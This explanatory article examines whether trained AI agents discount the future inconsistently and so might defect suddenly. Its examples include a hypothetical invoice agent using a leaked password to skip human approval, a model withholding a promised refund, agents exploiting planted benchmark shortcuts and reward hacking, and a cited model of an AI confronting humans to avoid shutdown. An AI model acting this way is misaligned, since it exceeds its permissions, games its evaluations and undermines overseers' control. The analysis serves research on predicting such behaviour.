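# Time-inconsistent discounting in learned agents and sudden opportunistic defection

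## Discounting, cooperation and trained agents: the background

Time-inconsistent discounting is a pattern in which an agent plans to wait for a larger reward, then takes a smaller one when it comes within reach. Economists and psychologists have studied it in people and animals for decades. Whether trained AI systems could choose this way is a newer question. It matters because such an agent might cooperate for a very long time and then stop at a moment no one could have predicted from its record.

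Suppose a company has an AI agent process its supplier invoices. The agent may pay an invoice only after a human has approved it, and the company rates the agent by the number of invoices it clears. It follows the rule for three thousand invoices. Then, one Friday, a backlog builds up, somebody leaves a manager's password in a shared folder, and the agent uses it to approve four hundred invoices. On Monday the company finds out and shuts the agent down. The agent did badly by its own measure, since it could have cleared many thousands more invoices by leaving the password alone. If someone had asked it the Tuesday before what it would do if a password turned up on Friday, it might have said, sincerely, that it would not use it. Could training produce an agent like that, whose ranking of two options flips because one of them is now close in time, and how could anyone tell it from an agent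 that had been waiting for such a chance all along?

Whether trained agents discount the future consistently matters for a hopeful argument about misaligned AI systems (those whose goals differ from what their makers intended). Some argue that such a system has reason to hold back for as long as it depends on people. The idea is Samuel Butler's, and according to *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), it holds under some conditions "but not automatically". The argument assumes that the system weighs the future consistently, so that if the expected loss outweighs the temptation when the system plans, it still does when the opportunity comes.

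The invoice agent is hypothetical, but an agent in a simulation has faced a much smaller temptation of the same general kind. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, runs Vending-Bench, in which a language model manages a vending machine business. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the second version, in which a run lasts a simulated year and many millions of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), and the score is the money balance at the end. In a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), Andon Labs showed a passage from a run with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The model had promised a customer a $3.50 refund but had not sent it. It wrote that the amount was small and that it had given its word, but also that "every dollar counts".

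This is weak evidence of time inconsistency. Keeping $3.50 adds the same amount to the final balance in any month, so a model that weighted every day of the year equally would have just as much reason to keep the money. Separating the two explanations requires a more exact account of what it means to weigh the future.

### Exponential discounting

Most people and animals prefer to receive a reward sooner rather than later. *Time Preference* (Cheung, 2024), a survey of how economists and psychologists measure this preference, describes it as a loss of subjective value as the delay to the reward grows. A discount function quantifies this loss by giving the weight an agent attaches to a reward according to how long it must wait for it.

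In the standard model of economics the weight falls by the same proportion for each added unit of delay. A reward worth x on arrival, and due in t periods, is worth

x · δ^t

now, where δ (the discount factor) is a number between 0 and 1. This is exponential discounting. With δ = 0.9 per day, a reward of 100 points is worth 90 if it comes tomorrow, 81 if it comes the day after, and about 35 if it comes in ten days.

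In the standard choice between a smaller-sooner and a larger-later reward, this agent can take 100 points on some day or 120 points one day later.

| Days until the 100 points are due | Present value of 100 points | Present value of 120 points a day later |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 34.9 | 37.7 |
| 1 | 90.0 | 97.2 |
| 0 | 100.0 | 108.0 |

Both values rise as the day approaches, and the larger reward's value stays 8% higher throughout. The agent compares x · δ^t with y · δ^(t+τ), where y is the larger reward and τ the extra wait. Dividing both by δ^t leaves x and y · δ^τ, neither of which depends on t. The time until the rewards arrive therefore doesn't affect which one is better, so the agent is time-consistent, meaning it never wants to revise its plan merely because time has passed.

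A less patient exponential discounter is also time-consistent. With δ = 0.8, the later 120 points are worth 96 when the 100 fall due, so this agent takes the 100, and it would have chosen them a month ahead as well. Cheung notes that, among people, differences in exponential patience predict how far-sighted choices are in general, but not whether someone will succumb to temptation. Predicting that requires a discount function of another shape, such as the hyperbolic one, whose weights fall steeply at first and slowly later. An agent that always takes the quick gain is therefore a poor example of time inconsistency, and its operators would probably notice its behavior in the first week.

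The economists who introduced exponential discounting did not treat it as the rational form and every other form as a defect. Paul Samuelson brought it into economics in 1937, and Saez-Marti and Weibull quote him as assuming a constant rate "for simplicity" and stressing that this was arbitrary. Frank Ramsey, who had used the same form in 1928, also explicitly declined to treat it as a norm, as *Temporal Neutrality Implies Exponential Temporal Discounting* points out. There is thus no presumption that a trained system must discount exponentially.

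### Why future dealings can keep a self-interested party cooperative

The link between discounting and cooperation can be explained with a simple game, the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. If both cooperate, each gets 3. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. If the game is played only once, a self-interested player has no reason to cooperate, because defecting gets them 5 rather than 3 against a cooperator and 1 rather than 0 against a defector.

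Repetition changes this because a player can make its moves depend on what the other did earlier. Game theorists call such plans trigger strategies. The most famous, according to the lecture notes *Game Theory*, is tit-for-tat, which repeats the other player's last move. The harshest is the Grim Strategy, which *Reputation and Repeated Games* defines as cooperating until someone defects, then defecting forever.

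Suppose both players follow it, and one of them considers defecting today. It would gain 2 points now (5 instead of 3) and lose 2 points in every later round (1 instead of 3). A player with discount factor δ values that stream of losses at

2δ + 2δ² + 2δ³ + … = 2δ / (1 − δ).

The loss from defecting is at least as large as the gain of 2 whenever δ is at least one half. At δ = 0.9, cooperating forever is worth 3 / (1 − 0.9) = 30, while defecting today is worth 5 + 9 = 14. At δ = 0.4 the figures are 5 and about 5.7, so the player defects at once. A player that cooperates does so because the future payoffs it would lose are worth more to it than the 2 points, not out of goodwill.

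The result depends on there being no known last round. If both players know that round 100 is the last, neither can lose future cooperation by defecting in it, so both defect. They then have no future cooperation to lose in round 99 either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. The textbook chapter *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* uses this argument to show that both players defect in every round. It also shows that always defecting is an equilibrium for the two players even when the game never ends, so a long future makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

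Cooperation can also be sustained in a game that will eventually end, as long as each round may be followed by another. If the probability of another round is p, a player weights a payoff t rounds ahead by (δp)^t, and the threshold of one half applies to δp. A patient player with δ = 0.9 that sees only an even chance of another round has δp = 0.45, and defects. *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó, 2004) tested the idea on people in a laboratory. A random rule decided whether each game went on, and games of fixed length served as controls. The prospect of further rounds significantly reduced opportunistic behaviour.

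An exponential discounter in the endless game faces the same future in round 1,000 as in round 1, so it makes the same decision. If it defects after a thousand rounds of cooperation, its situation or its beliefs must have changed. For instance, the temptation may have grown. At δ = 0.9, a single chance to collect more than 21 points by defecting outweighs the value of continued cooperation, since 21 + 9 = 30. An exponential discounter offered 25 points in round 1,000 will therefore defect, but it would also have said in round 1 (if it answered truthfully) that it would take such an offer. An agent with inconsistent preferences plans to refuse the 25 and then accepts it. An observer can't tell the two agents apart from their behavior without having asked about their plans beforehand.

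Patience favours cooperation when defecting means losing future benefits, but it can also favour conflict. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models an AI that might be shut down and can confront humans to prevent it. In this model, only agents with a sufficiently high discount factor have reason to do so, because only they care enough about the future that confrontation would secure.

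### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model is a neural network that is first trained to predict the next fragment of text in a very large body of human writing. During this stage, called pretraining, the model learns much of what people have written about waiting, saving, promising and giving in to temptation.

Developers then train the model with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a scoring procedure assigns a number, called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the network to make behaviour that received higher rewards more likely. An episode is one run of a task, from start to final reward. To turn the model into an agent, developers connect it to tools in a loop, so it can act, see the result and act again.

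*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) gives an idea of what this looks like at small scale. The researchers trained four open models on 1,461 hard programming problems for 500 steps. A submission earned reward for passing a program checker, plus some reward for the format of its reasoning. The researchers deliberately made this checker leaky and used a separate, strict checker only for auditing, with no effect on the reward. This let them watch for reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the job it was supposed to measure.

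When an episode contains several rewards, the algorithm needs a rule for adding them up. The usual rule is the exponential one again:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the successive rewards, and γ is the training procedure's discount factor, which the developers set. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. At γ = 1, all rewards in the episode count equally. The sum does not include anything that happens after the episode ends.

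A model trained with an exponential rule need not itself discount exponentially, or with the same factor. The factor γ is part of the training procedure, while the finished agent's discount function describes how it chooses, and those choices also reflect habits from pretraining and from whatever its training tasks happened to reward. One such habit may be a readiness to take quick gains. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) reports that on hard problems, leading coding models tend to obtain the answer instead of deriving it, and attributes this to a "learned shortcut" from training environments where the answer could be found. The paper could not confirm this explanation from the models' training records. If it is right, an agent could take shortcuts without discounting the future at all.

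Saying that such an agent prefers one thing to another describes a pattern in its choices and implies nothing about whether it experiences anything. Strategic behaviour does not require experience either. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes the idea that a misaligned AI must be conscious to pose a threat as a common misconception.

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) measured a preference in this sense. It gave seven agents data-modelling tasks with a planted shortcut that raised the visible score but failed on hidden data. Claude Opus 4.6 exploited the shortcut in 76.1% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 50.0%, so by this measure Opus 4.6 had the stronger preference for it. In most runs where agents cheated, they also named the shortcut or questioned the method in writing, which is one reason to judge a model's preferences by what it chooses rather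 than by what it writes about the choice.

The same agent sometimes took the shortcut and sometimes didn't on tasks of identical structure. Prasad and colleagues interpret this as a stochastic tendency, which complicates the invoice case. An agent that breaks a rule at random, on average once in every 5,000 tasks, has about a 55% chance of completing 3,000 tasks without a breach. Its first breach would look sudden even though neither its preferences nor its situation had changed.

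## Time-inconsistent preferences and how a reversal arises

A time-inconsistent agent makes a plan and then predictably drops it, because its ranking of two options depends on how far away they are. The economist Robert Strotz described the problem in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1956). He imagined a person who chooses the best plan for using up a fixed stock of goods over some years and is free to reconsider later. He concluded that this person would generally not keep to the plan, even if their wants and means turned out exactly as expected.

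### What time consistency requires

An agent is time-consistent if its ranking of any two dated rewards stays the same over time. For example, if on 1 March it prefers 100 points on 20 April to 50 points on 10 April, it must still have that preference on 1 April and on 10 April, when it could take the 50 points immediately.

In *Time Consistency*, Halevy (2015) distinguishes time consistency from two related properties. Stationarity means that an agent's preference between two rewards, as judged on a single day, stays the same if both are delayed by the same number of days. Time invariance means that the agent judges a reward by its distance from the present, so it chooses the same way between 50 now and 100 in ten days whether it is asked in March or in April. Halevy proves that any two of these three properties imply the third.

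The proof matters for testing agents. Suppose an experimenter asks an agent, in one sitting, to choose between 50 now and 100 in ten days, and then between the same two rewards with both delayed by a month. The two answers show whether the agent's preferences are stationary. Unless time invariance also holds, they don't show whether the agent would keep to its plan. The experimenter can test that directly by asking again after a month, when the 50 is available immediately.

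Time consistency does not require patience. An agent that discounts exponentially with δ = 0.8 per day is time-consistent, although it gives a reward a month away only about 0.1% of the weight of an immediate one.

### The hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic formulas

A hyperbolic discounter values a reward of x, due in t days, at

x / (1 + kt).

The larger k is, the less patient the agent. Its discount rate is k / (1 + kt), which shrinks as the delay t grows. At k = 0.25 a day, the rate is 25% a day for an immediate reward and about 3% a day for a reward a month away.

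According to Laibson's *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997), Chung and Herrnstein proposed curves of this family in 1961 to describe the results of animal experiments. The psychiatrist George Ainslie argued from 1975 onwards that such curves help explain why people struggle with self-control. Cheung credits the version of the formula that psychologists now use to Mazur, who published it in 1987.

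Quasi-hyperbolic discounting keeps the exponential weights and multiplies all of them, except the one on the present, by an extra factor β between 0 and 1. The weights on today, tomorrow and the following days are

1, βδ, βδ², βδ³, …

*On second-best national saving and game-equilibrium growth* (Phelps and Pollak, 1968) uses this form to model generations that care about their descendants, but less than they care about themselves. Laibson applied it to a single person, whose successive selves disagree much as the generations do. Today, a reward due the day after tomorrow has δ times the weight of one due tomorrow. When tomorrow comes, that ratio drops to βδ, because the nearer reward is then immediate and no longer carries the factor β.

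### A reversal in numbers

An agent that discounts hyperbolically with k = 0.25 per day can choose between 50 points in t days and 100 points in t + 10 days. It values the first at 50 / (1 + 0.25t) and the second at 100 / (1 + 0.25(t + 10)).

| Days until the 50 points are due | Present value of 50 points | Present value of 100 points ten days later | The agent prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5.9 | 9.1 | to wait |
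| 10 | 14.3 | 16.7 | to wait |
| 6 | 20.0 | 20.0 | neither |
| 3 | 28.6 | 23.5 | the 50 |
| 0 | 50.0 | 28.6 | the 50 |

While the 50 points are more than six days away, the agent plans to wait for the 100. Once they are less than six days away, it prefers the 50. Its preference reverses even though it has learned nothing new and k has not changed.

The reversal happens because the same ten-day wait reduces a reward's weight by a larger proportion when it starts now. When the 50 are 30 days away, waiting ten more days raises the divisor from 8.5 to 11, which lowers the weight by a little under a quarter. When the 50 are available now, the same wait raises the divisor from 1 to 3.5, which lowers the weight by more than 70%. A reward twice as large can make up for the first reduction but not the second.

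For any smaller reward x and larger reward y, due τ days apart, setting the two values equal gives the switching point:

t = xτ / (y − x) − 1/k.

Here the switching point is 10 − 4 = 6 days. If k is below 0.1, the result is negative, so the agent waits even when it could have the 50 immediately. As k grows, the switching point approaches ten days but never passes it, so even a very impatient hyperbolic agent would plan to wait if asked more than ten days ahead.

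An exponential agent never switches between these two rewards. At every distance, it waits if δ is above about 0.933 and takes the 50 if δ is lower.

An agent can be fairly patient and still be inconsistent. A hyperbolic discounter with k = 0.02 gives a reward a year away 12% of the weight of an immediate one, so it is far more patient than the exponential agent with δ = 0.8. It never reverses its choice between 50 and 100 points. But when it must choose between 100 points and 115 points ten days later, it at first plans to wait for the 115, then switches to the 100 about 17 days before the 100 is due.

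As Cheung describes it, a hyperbolic chooser can switch some time before the smaller reward arrives, while a quasi-hyperbolic one switches only when it can have that reward immediately. With β = 0.5 and δ = 0.99, the day before the 50 falls due, the quasi-hyperbolic agent values it at 24.8 and the later 100 at 44.8. A day later the values are 50 and 45.2, and it takes the 50. This difference matters a lot to someone supervising an agent. Five days ahead, a truthful hyperbolic agent would already say, if asked, that it now wanted the 50, whereas the quasi-hyperbolic agent would still sincerely promise to wait for the 100 on the evening before the 50 fell due.

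An agent with time-inconsistent preferences reverses its choice only if the immediate reward is tempting enough. Laibson draws the quasi-hyperbolic curve with β = 0.6 and δ = 0.99. An agent with these parameters values the 100 at 54.3 when the 50 is available immediately, so it waits for the 100.

Researchers disagree about which formula better describes how people actually choose. Ainslie, in *"Eyes Open" Self-Control*, argues for going back to the pure hyperbola because people often resist a temptation while paying full attention to it, which he thinks the quasi-hyperbolic form has difficulty predicting. The hyperbola gives distant rewards relatively high weights, which in his account can motivate people to treat each choice as a forecast of their later ones and to hold out for that reason. He concedes that the theory then no longer uniquely predicts a person's choices from the incentives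 they have faced.

### Why exponential discounting is the exception

Strotz separated two reasons for giving a future pleasure a particular weight. He might care about drinking champagne next 26 September because it is his birthday, or because the day is a certain time away. If only the date matters, the weight stays the same as the day approaches. Inconsistency can arise only if the time remaining matters, because he then applies the same discount curve from a new starting point each morning and the weight changes.

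A preference reversal arises for some pair of rewards under every discount curve except the exponential. Let d(t) be the weight the agent gives a reward t days away, with d(0) = 1. Today the agent trades off a reward due in s days against one due a day later by the ratio d(s + 1) / d(s). Tomorrow both rewards will be one day closer, so the ratio will be d(s) / d(s − 1). The agent never reverses its preference between any such pair only if the two ratios are equal for every s. Every ratio then equals d(1), and calling that number δ gives d(t) = δ^t, which is exponential discounting.

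If the relative weight of two rewards a fixed time apart changes as they get closer, an agent will reverse its preference between some pair of rewards. For the agent with k = 0.25, a reward ten days later carries 77% of the weight of the earlier one when the earlier one is a month away, but 29% when it is immediately available. If the smaller, earlier reward is worth between 29% and 77% of the larger one, the agent will therefore prefer the larger reward at first and switch to the smaller one during that month. Strotz called exponential discounting, which avoids such reversals, the "harmony case". In his example, a person decides in 1956 how to divide consumption between 1957 and 1958, and makes the same choice on reconsidering it in 1957.

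This argument assumes that the agent uses the same curve at every age. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, drop the assumption. They let an agent at age k attach its own weight, d(k, t), to a reward due at time t, so that it might, for example, become more far-sighted as it grows older. They call the weights consistent if an agent that maximises by them would choose the same action in every situation at whatever age it made the plan. Their theorem is that this holds exactly when, for every age k, there is a constant α such that

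d(k, t) = α · d(1, t) for all t from k onwards.

To avoid a reversal, the later weights must equal the first weights multiplied by a single constant. This rescaling leaves the ranking of options unchanged.

The theorem allows many time-consistent agents that do not discount exponentially. For example, an agent can care equally about every step up to a fixed final date and not at all about anything afterwards. Vending-Bench, the simulated vending business, would suit such an agent because it scores only the balance at the end of the year. The agent may still behave differently in the last week, when it has less to lose, but it could have planned that change on the first day. Even hyperbolic discounting is consistent if the agent always measures delays from one fixed starting date.

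An agent that always looks the same number of steps ahead has time-inconsistent preferences. Lattimore and Hutter describe one that counts only the present step and the next, in an environment where it can cash in or wait. Cashing in pays 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. At the first step the agent waits, intending to collect the 2/3. At the second it sees 3/4 one step away and waits again. It keeps waiting forever and never collects a reward. An exponential agent with a discount factor of 0.9 would cash in at the third step. Time inconsistency can make an agent put off a reward as well as grab one.

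Small departures from consistency do less damage. Lattimore and Hutter prove that the loss from repeated replanning, measured by the agent's original weights, is at most roughly the sum of the changes in its weights from one step to the next. Rounding errors in an exponential rule therefore matter little. But the sum can grow with the number of steps, and they construct a case in which the loss nearly reaches this limit.

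### Naive, sophisticated and resolute agents

A discount function with reversals in it does not settle what an agent will do, because the agent may or may not allow for its own later choices. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, define three ways of acting on such a function:

- A naive agent makes the best plan from where it stands, takes the first step of it, and then plans afresh, without allowing for the fact that it may not carry out the rest.
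- A sophisticated agent foresees what it will do later and chooses the best action given that.
- A resolute agent keeps discounting as though it were still at the start, and so carries out its first plan.

If the agents start 30 days ahead of the choice between 50 and 100, the naive agent plans to wait for the 100 but ends up taking the 50. The sophisticated agent expects to take the 50, and does. The resolute agent waits and gets the 100. Being resolute is different from being patient, because the same agent starting three days ahead would have planned to take the 50 and kept to that plan.

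The naive and sophisticated agents behave differently when they can influence their later choice. Suppose that 30 days ahead, and only then, each can give up 2 points to have the 50 withdrawn.

| Agent | Without the offer | With the offer |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Plans to wait, takes the 50 | Sees no need to pay, takes the 50 |
| Sophisticated | Expects to take the 50, and does | Pays 2, gets the 100 |
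| Resolute | Waits, gets the 100 | Sees no need to pay, gets the 100 |

At that distance, the sophisticated agent values the later 100 points at 9.1 and the 50 at only 5.9, so it would give up as much as 3.2 points to make sure it gets the 100. Strotz called this precommitment and gave an example from his own life. He took his salary in twelve monthly payments instead of nine, although he could have used the interest.

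When precommitment is impossible, Strotz's person with insight falls back on what he called consistent planning, rejecting any plan they would not follow through. In Skalse and Abate's example, an agent with k = 1 can buy a gym membership (−1), then exercise (−16), then enjoy the benefits (+30), and it can go home at any point for 0. At the start, the full course is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1. Once the agent has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so it would rather go home. The resolute agent buys and exercises anyway. The naive agent buys and then goes home, wasting its money. The sophisticated agent never buys, because it foresees that it would go home.

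A sophisticated agent therefore avoids paying for the membership but still does not go to the gym. Its foresight also does not always determine what it will do. In the game where waiting always looks better, Lattimore and Hutter find two plans that a sophisticated agent could follow. It could cash in at every odd step or at every even step, and either plan is sensible if the agent expects its later selves to stick to it.

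Skalse and Abate prove that the three kinds of agent behave identically under exponential discounting. Under other kinds of discounting, an observer may still find it hard to tell which kind an agent is. If no lock is offered, the naive and sophisticated agents both take the 50 and differ only in their forecasts. The resolute agent looks just like a patient agent that discounts exponentially.

Recovering an agent's goals is harder still. Skalse and Abate's main result concerns inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's goals from its behaviour. They prove that even an observer who knows a somewhat noisy agent's discount function and has unlimited observations of its behaviour generally can't infer its goals well enough to say what an exponential discounter with the same goals would do. An observer who must also infer the discount function has less to go on.

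Strotz supposed that most people are born with discount curves that overvalue the near future, and that parents and social pressure teach them to plan at a constant discount rate. He thought this training changes some people's tastes, while others keep their original curve and only learn to behave consistently. He attributed the second group's splurges and binges to moments when they act on the original curve. He had no data for this, but if he was right, a long record of consistent choices does not show whether a person's tastes have changed or only their behavior.

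### Changes of mind with another cause

An agent can abandon a plan even if its time preferences are consistent. Suppose an agent that discounts exponentially, with δ = 0.95, plans to pass up a reward of 50 and wait for a later reward of 100, which will be worth 59.9 to it on the day the 50 is due. That morning, it learns that there is a one-in-four chance the 100 will never arrive. The expected value of waiting drops to 44.9, so it takes the 50.

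This agent has kept to its plan, if a plan is, as Lattimore and Hutter define it, a rule that gives an action for every possible history of events. Bad news changes which part of the rule applies, and a month earlier the agent already planned to take the 50 if it heard such news. A time-inconsistent agent, by contrast, reaches a situation that its plan covered and takes a different action from the one it had planned. Strotz excluded new information by assuming that all expectations come true.

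Real agents rarely have plans this complete, so it can be hard to tell a preference reversal from a failure to foresee the situation. On Tuesday, the invoice agent in the opening example might say it would leave a password alone because it had never considered a backlog of four hundred invoices. If it then used the password on Friday, that would show a gap in its forecast and may not be evidence about its discounting. To tell the two explanations apart, whoever asks on Tuesday has to describe Friday's situation in full.

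Changes of taste are more confusing, partly because economists often call Strotz's problem one of changing tastes, as *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* does. Strotz himself denied that the person's tastes have changed "in any unexpected way". He wrote that today's person has "a new discount function", but only in the sense that the old one has shifted forward in time.

Now suppose that the agent's tastes change, and δ falls from 0.95 to 0.9 between the plan and the choice. This agent also plans to wait and then takes the 50. By Halevy's definition it is not time-consistent, since its ranking of two dated rewards has changed. It violates time invariance because it now discounts the same delay more heavily, whereas a hyperbolic agent satisfies time invariance but violates stationarity.

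The two agents respond differently to a new choice, offered after each has taken its 50 points, between 50 points in 30 days and 100 points in 40. The agent whose δ has fallen says it will take the 50, which it now prefers at every distance. The hyperbolic agent again plans to wait for the 100. A lapse by an AI system therefore points towards inconsistent discounting if the system afterwards has the same good intentions as before. If its intentions are different, the lapse points towards a change in what the system values, which further training might have caused.

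Some apparent reversals involve no change of mind. In the blog post *Time consistency and stationarity*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz imagines someone who likes wine now and then but not every day. They had none yesterday and will have none tomorrow, so they want a glass today. They know they will have wine in nine days, so they would rather go without in ten. These preferences violate stationarity, but when the tenth day comes, the person still wants no wine, as planned.

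Schwarz concludes that a preference between two dated rewards depends on what the agent expects before and after them. He adds that Halevy tacitly assumes in his proof that it does not, although Halevy states that his paper places no such restriction on preferences. If Schwarz is right, an experimenter who moves a choice to a different date must keep the surrounding circumstances the same. Otherwise, an agent that refuses a shortcut in a quiet week and takes it in a busy one may seem to have reversed its preference because the shortcut was near, even though it would have made the same two choices if asked at the start.

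## Preference reversals in people and animals, and what causes them

The quickest test for a preference reversal is to add a front-end delay, an equal wait before both options, and see in a single sitting whether the choice changes. As the previous section explained, showing that someone breaks a plan requires asking them again once the time has passed. That slower test is harder to run, so most of the early evidence comes from front-end delays.

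### Adding the same wait to both rewards

Ainslie and Herrnstein (1981), in *Preference reversal and delayed reinforcement*, let six hungry pigeons choose between two keys. One gave two seconds of access to food, and the other gave four seconds of access but made the bird wait four seconds longer. Every trial lasted a minute, so a bird couldn't get more meals by choosing the quicker reward. When the smaller reward came almost at once, all six birds preferred it. The experimenters then lengthened the wait for both rewards, up to 12 seconds for the smaller one. By the time the wait for the smaller reward reached 8 seconds, every bird had switched to the larger.

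When the experimenters made the smaller reward immediate again, four birds went back to it. The other two kept choosing the larger reward on every trial. The experiment ran for 320 sessions over eleven months, so these two may have formed a habit of waiting, though six birds are too few to tell.

The pigeons could not change their choice within a trial, because a single peck decided it. In an earlier experiment, three of ten pigeons learned to peck a key that removed the smaller reward in advance, so that they could not choose it later. They did not peck the key when it had no such effect.

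People reverse in much the same way when asked about money. In *Temporal Discounting and Preference Reversals in Choice Between Delayed Outcomes*, Green, Fristoe and Myerson (1994) offered people hypothetical choices between $20 and $50, $100 and $250, and $500 and $1,250. People who chose the smaller, earlier amount switched to the larger, later one when the same delay was added before both. Holt (2009) reports in *Temporal Discounting* that the share who chose the $50 rose as that delay grew.

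The experiment also tested the hyperbolic formula. If the smaller reward x is due in t and the larger reward y in T, the switching-point formula from the previous section can be rearranged as

T = (y/x) · t + (y/x − 1) / k.

The hyperbolic formula predicts a straight line when T is plotted against t. Because y is 2.5 times x in all three pairs, the lines should coincide if k is the same for each, but they did not. The intercept, which here equals 1.5/k, rose with the amounts, which suggests that people discount large sums less steeply than small ones. For most participants the points also lay on a curve that flattened out, which neither the hyperbolic nor the exponential formula predicts. Participants did reverse their preferences, but the hyperbolic formula fitted their choices only roughly.

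In *Preference Reversals Due to Myopic Discounting of Delayed Reward* (Kirby and Herrnstein, 1995), 34 of 36 participants switched from a larger, later reward to a smaller, earlier one as the experimenters shortened both delays.

### A week between the plan and the choice

In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) promised 200 employees at workplaces in Amsterdam a free snack in a week's time, either just after lunch or late in the afternoon. Each person chose a snack in advance from healthy options (apples and bananas) and unhealthy ones (chocolate bars, crisps and nuts). The experimenters came back at the promised time, claimed not to know what anyone had picked, and let everyone choose again.

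There were 50 people in each of four groups, which differed in whether people were likely to be hungry on the two occasions.

| When planning | When choosing | Planned a healthy snack | Of those, switched to an unhealthy one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 11 | 82% |
| Not hungry | Hungry | 23 | 82% |
| Hungry | Not hungry | 28 | 69% |
| Not hungry | Not hungry | 37 | 62% |

Of the 99 people who had planned to have fruit, about 70 took something else when the snacks arrived. Of the 101 who had planned to have an unhealthy snack, only about five switched to fruit. If people had chosen at random, they would have changed their minds in both directions.

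Hunger explains part of the pattern. Among people choosing a snack for a late afternoon, 78% of those who were hungry when they chose planned an unhealthy one, against 54% of those who had just eaten. They were planning partly for their current appetite instead of their future one. But hunger can't explain the reversals in the first and last rows, where people were about as hungry on both occasions and most of those who had planned to have fruit still changed their minds.

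Read and van Leeuwen attribute these reversals to present bias. Both snacks arrive at the same moment, but their benefits come at different times. In their example, fruit is worth 25 in the first period and 200 in the second, while chocolate is worth 100 in each. With β = 0.5 and δ = 1, a person choosing a snack to eat now values the fruit at 25 + 100 = 125 and the chocolate at 100 + 50 = 150. If the snack is one period away, β applies to the benefits in both periods, so the fruit is worth 112.5 and the chocolate 100.

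Some participants may also have named fruit to impress the researchers, in which case they never had the plan they seemed to break. Read and van Leeuwen think the plans had some influence on what people chose, because those who had planned to have fruit were more likely to choose it, even when hungry.

### Money and work

Choices between payment dates are a poor measure of impatience, because someone who will receive $50 next month can spend $50 of their savings today. People have no equivalent of savings for an hour of tedious work, so their choices about when to do it are a better measure.

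In *Working over Time*, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2015) asked people to divide real tasks between an earlier and a later date, then let them revise the division when the earlier date came. A companion study used money instead of tasks. They found very little time inconsistency in choices about money and considerably more present bias in choices about work. People who were more present-biased about work were also more likely to want a commitment device that would hold them to their first allocation. This looks like the sophistication described in the previous section.

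Later work has mostly found the same contrast. Cerrone and colleagues (2026) summarise the literature as showing robust present bias for effort, but often small or statistically insignificant effects for money. They describe experiments that measure sophistication more directly, by comparing how much work people predict they will choose to do with how much they then choose.

Present bias also seems to depend on whether the consequence of a choice is certain. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide thirty to fifty minutes of tasks between two weeks, and compared choices made two days ahead with choices made when the work was imminent. Present bias was far greater when the consequence was certain. To save money, experimenters often carry out only one of a participant's choices, picked at random. If Reddinger is right, experiments that do this may understate present bias.

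### Hyperbolic choices without any delay

Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024), in *Complexity and Time*, argue that much of what looks like hyperbolic discounting comes from the difficulty of working out what a delayed payment is worth. To test this, they asked participants to value delayed payments, such as $50 in twelve months, and "atemporal mirrors" of them, such as $50 reduced by 4% twelve times and paid immediately. The mirror has one correct answer, about $30.64, which doesn't depend on how patient the participant is.

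People systematically undervalued payments that shrank a few times and overvalued payments that shrank many times. These errors produce a hyperbolic pattern, for example when someone starts with a guess of $25 and moves only halfway towards the correct answer.

| Times $50 shrinks by 4% | Correct value | Halfway answer | Shrinkage per step that the answer implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $48.00 | $36.50 | 27% |
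| 12 | $30.64 | $27.82 | 4.8% |
| 84 | $1.62 | $13.31 | 1.6% |

The true rate is always 4%, but the rate implied by the answers starts very high and then falls, as a hyperbolic discounter's would.

The real participants' errors were large enough to account for most of the usual pattern. With delayed payments, the annual discount rate implied by people's choices fell by 5.6 percentage points for each extra year of delay. In the mirrors it fell by 4.8 points for every twelve extra steps, which is 86% as much. Fitting the quasi-hyperbolic formula to the mirrors gave β = 0.85, which economists would normally read as strong present bias, even though every payment in the mirrors was immediate. People's answers in one task also predicted their answers in the other, with a correlation of 0.34.

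Two further results support the argument. Enke and colleagues asked people how sure they were of their valuations and repeated some of the choices. In decisions where people were sure and consistent, the discount rate fell with delay only a tenth as much as in the rest. When the experimenters wrote the amounts or dates as arithmetic problems and set a time limit, people's choices became more hyperbolic.

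The authors conclude from the first of these results that errors cause at least 90% of the decline in the discount rate. This assumes that people who are sure of their answers have the same underlying preferences as people who aren't, which may be false. For instance, people with steady preferences may find the questions easier.

The 2023 version of the paper, *Complexity and Hyperbolic Discounting*, reports that front-end delays made people considerably more patient about delayed payments. The effect was no larger among people who were unsure, did not grow when the questions became harder, and did not appear in the mirrors. So valuation errors seem to explain the shape of the curve but not the reversals.

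These two results are compatible because a discount curve usually mixes up the length of a wait with how soon it begins. An experimenter who compares money now with money in one month, one year and seven years varies the length of the wait, but a preference reversal depends on how soon a wait of fixed length begins. In these experiments, the discount rate fell as the wait got longer, even when the wait began a month from now. People were also less patient when the experimenters split one long wait into two shorter ones and asked about each. Someone could therefore be insensitive to the length of a wait, and produce a clearly hyperbolic curve, without ever being tempted to change a plan.

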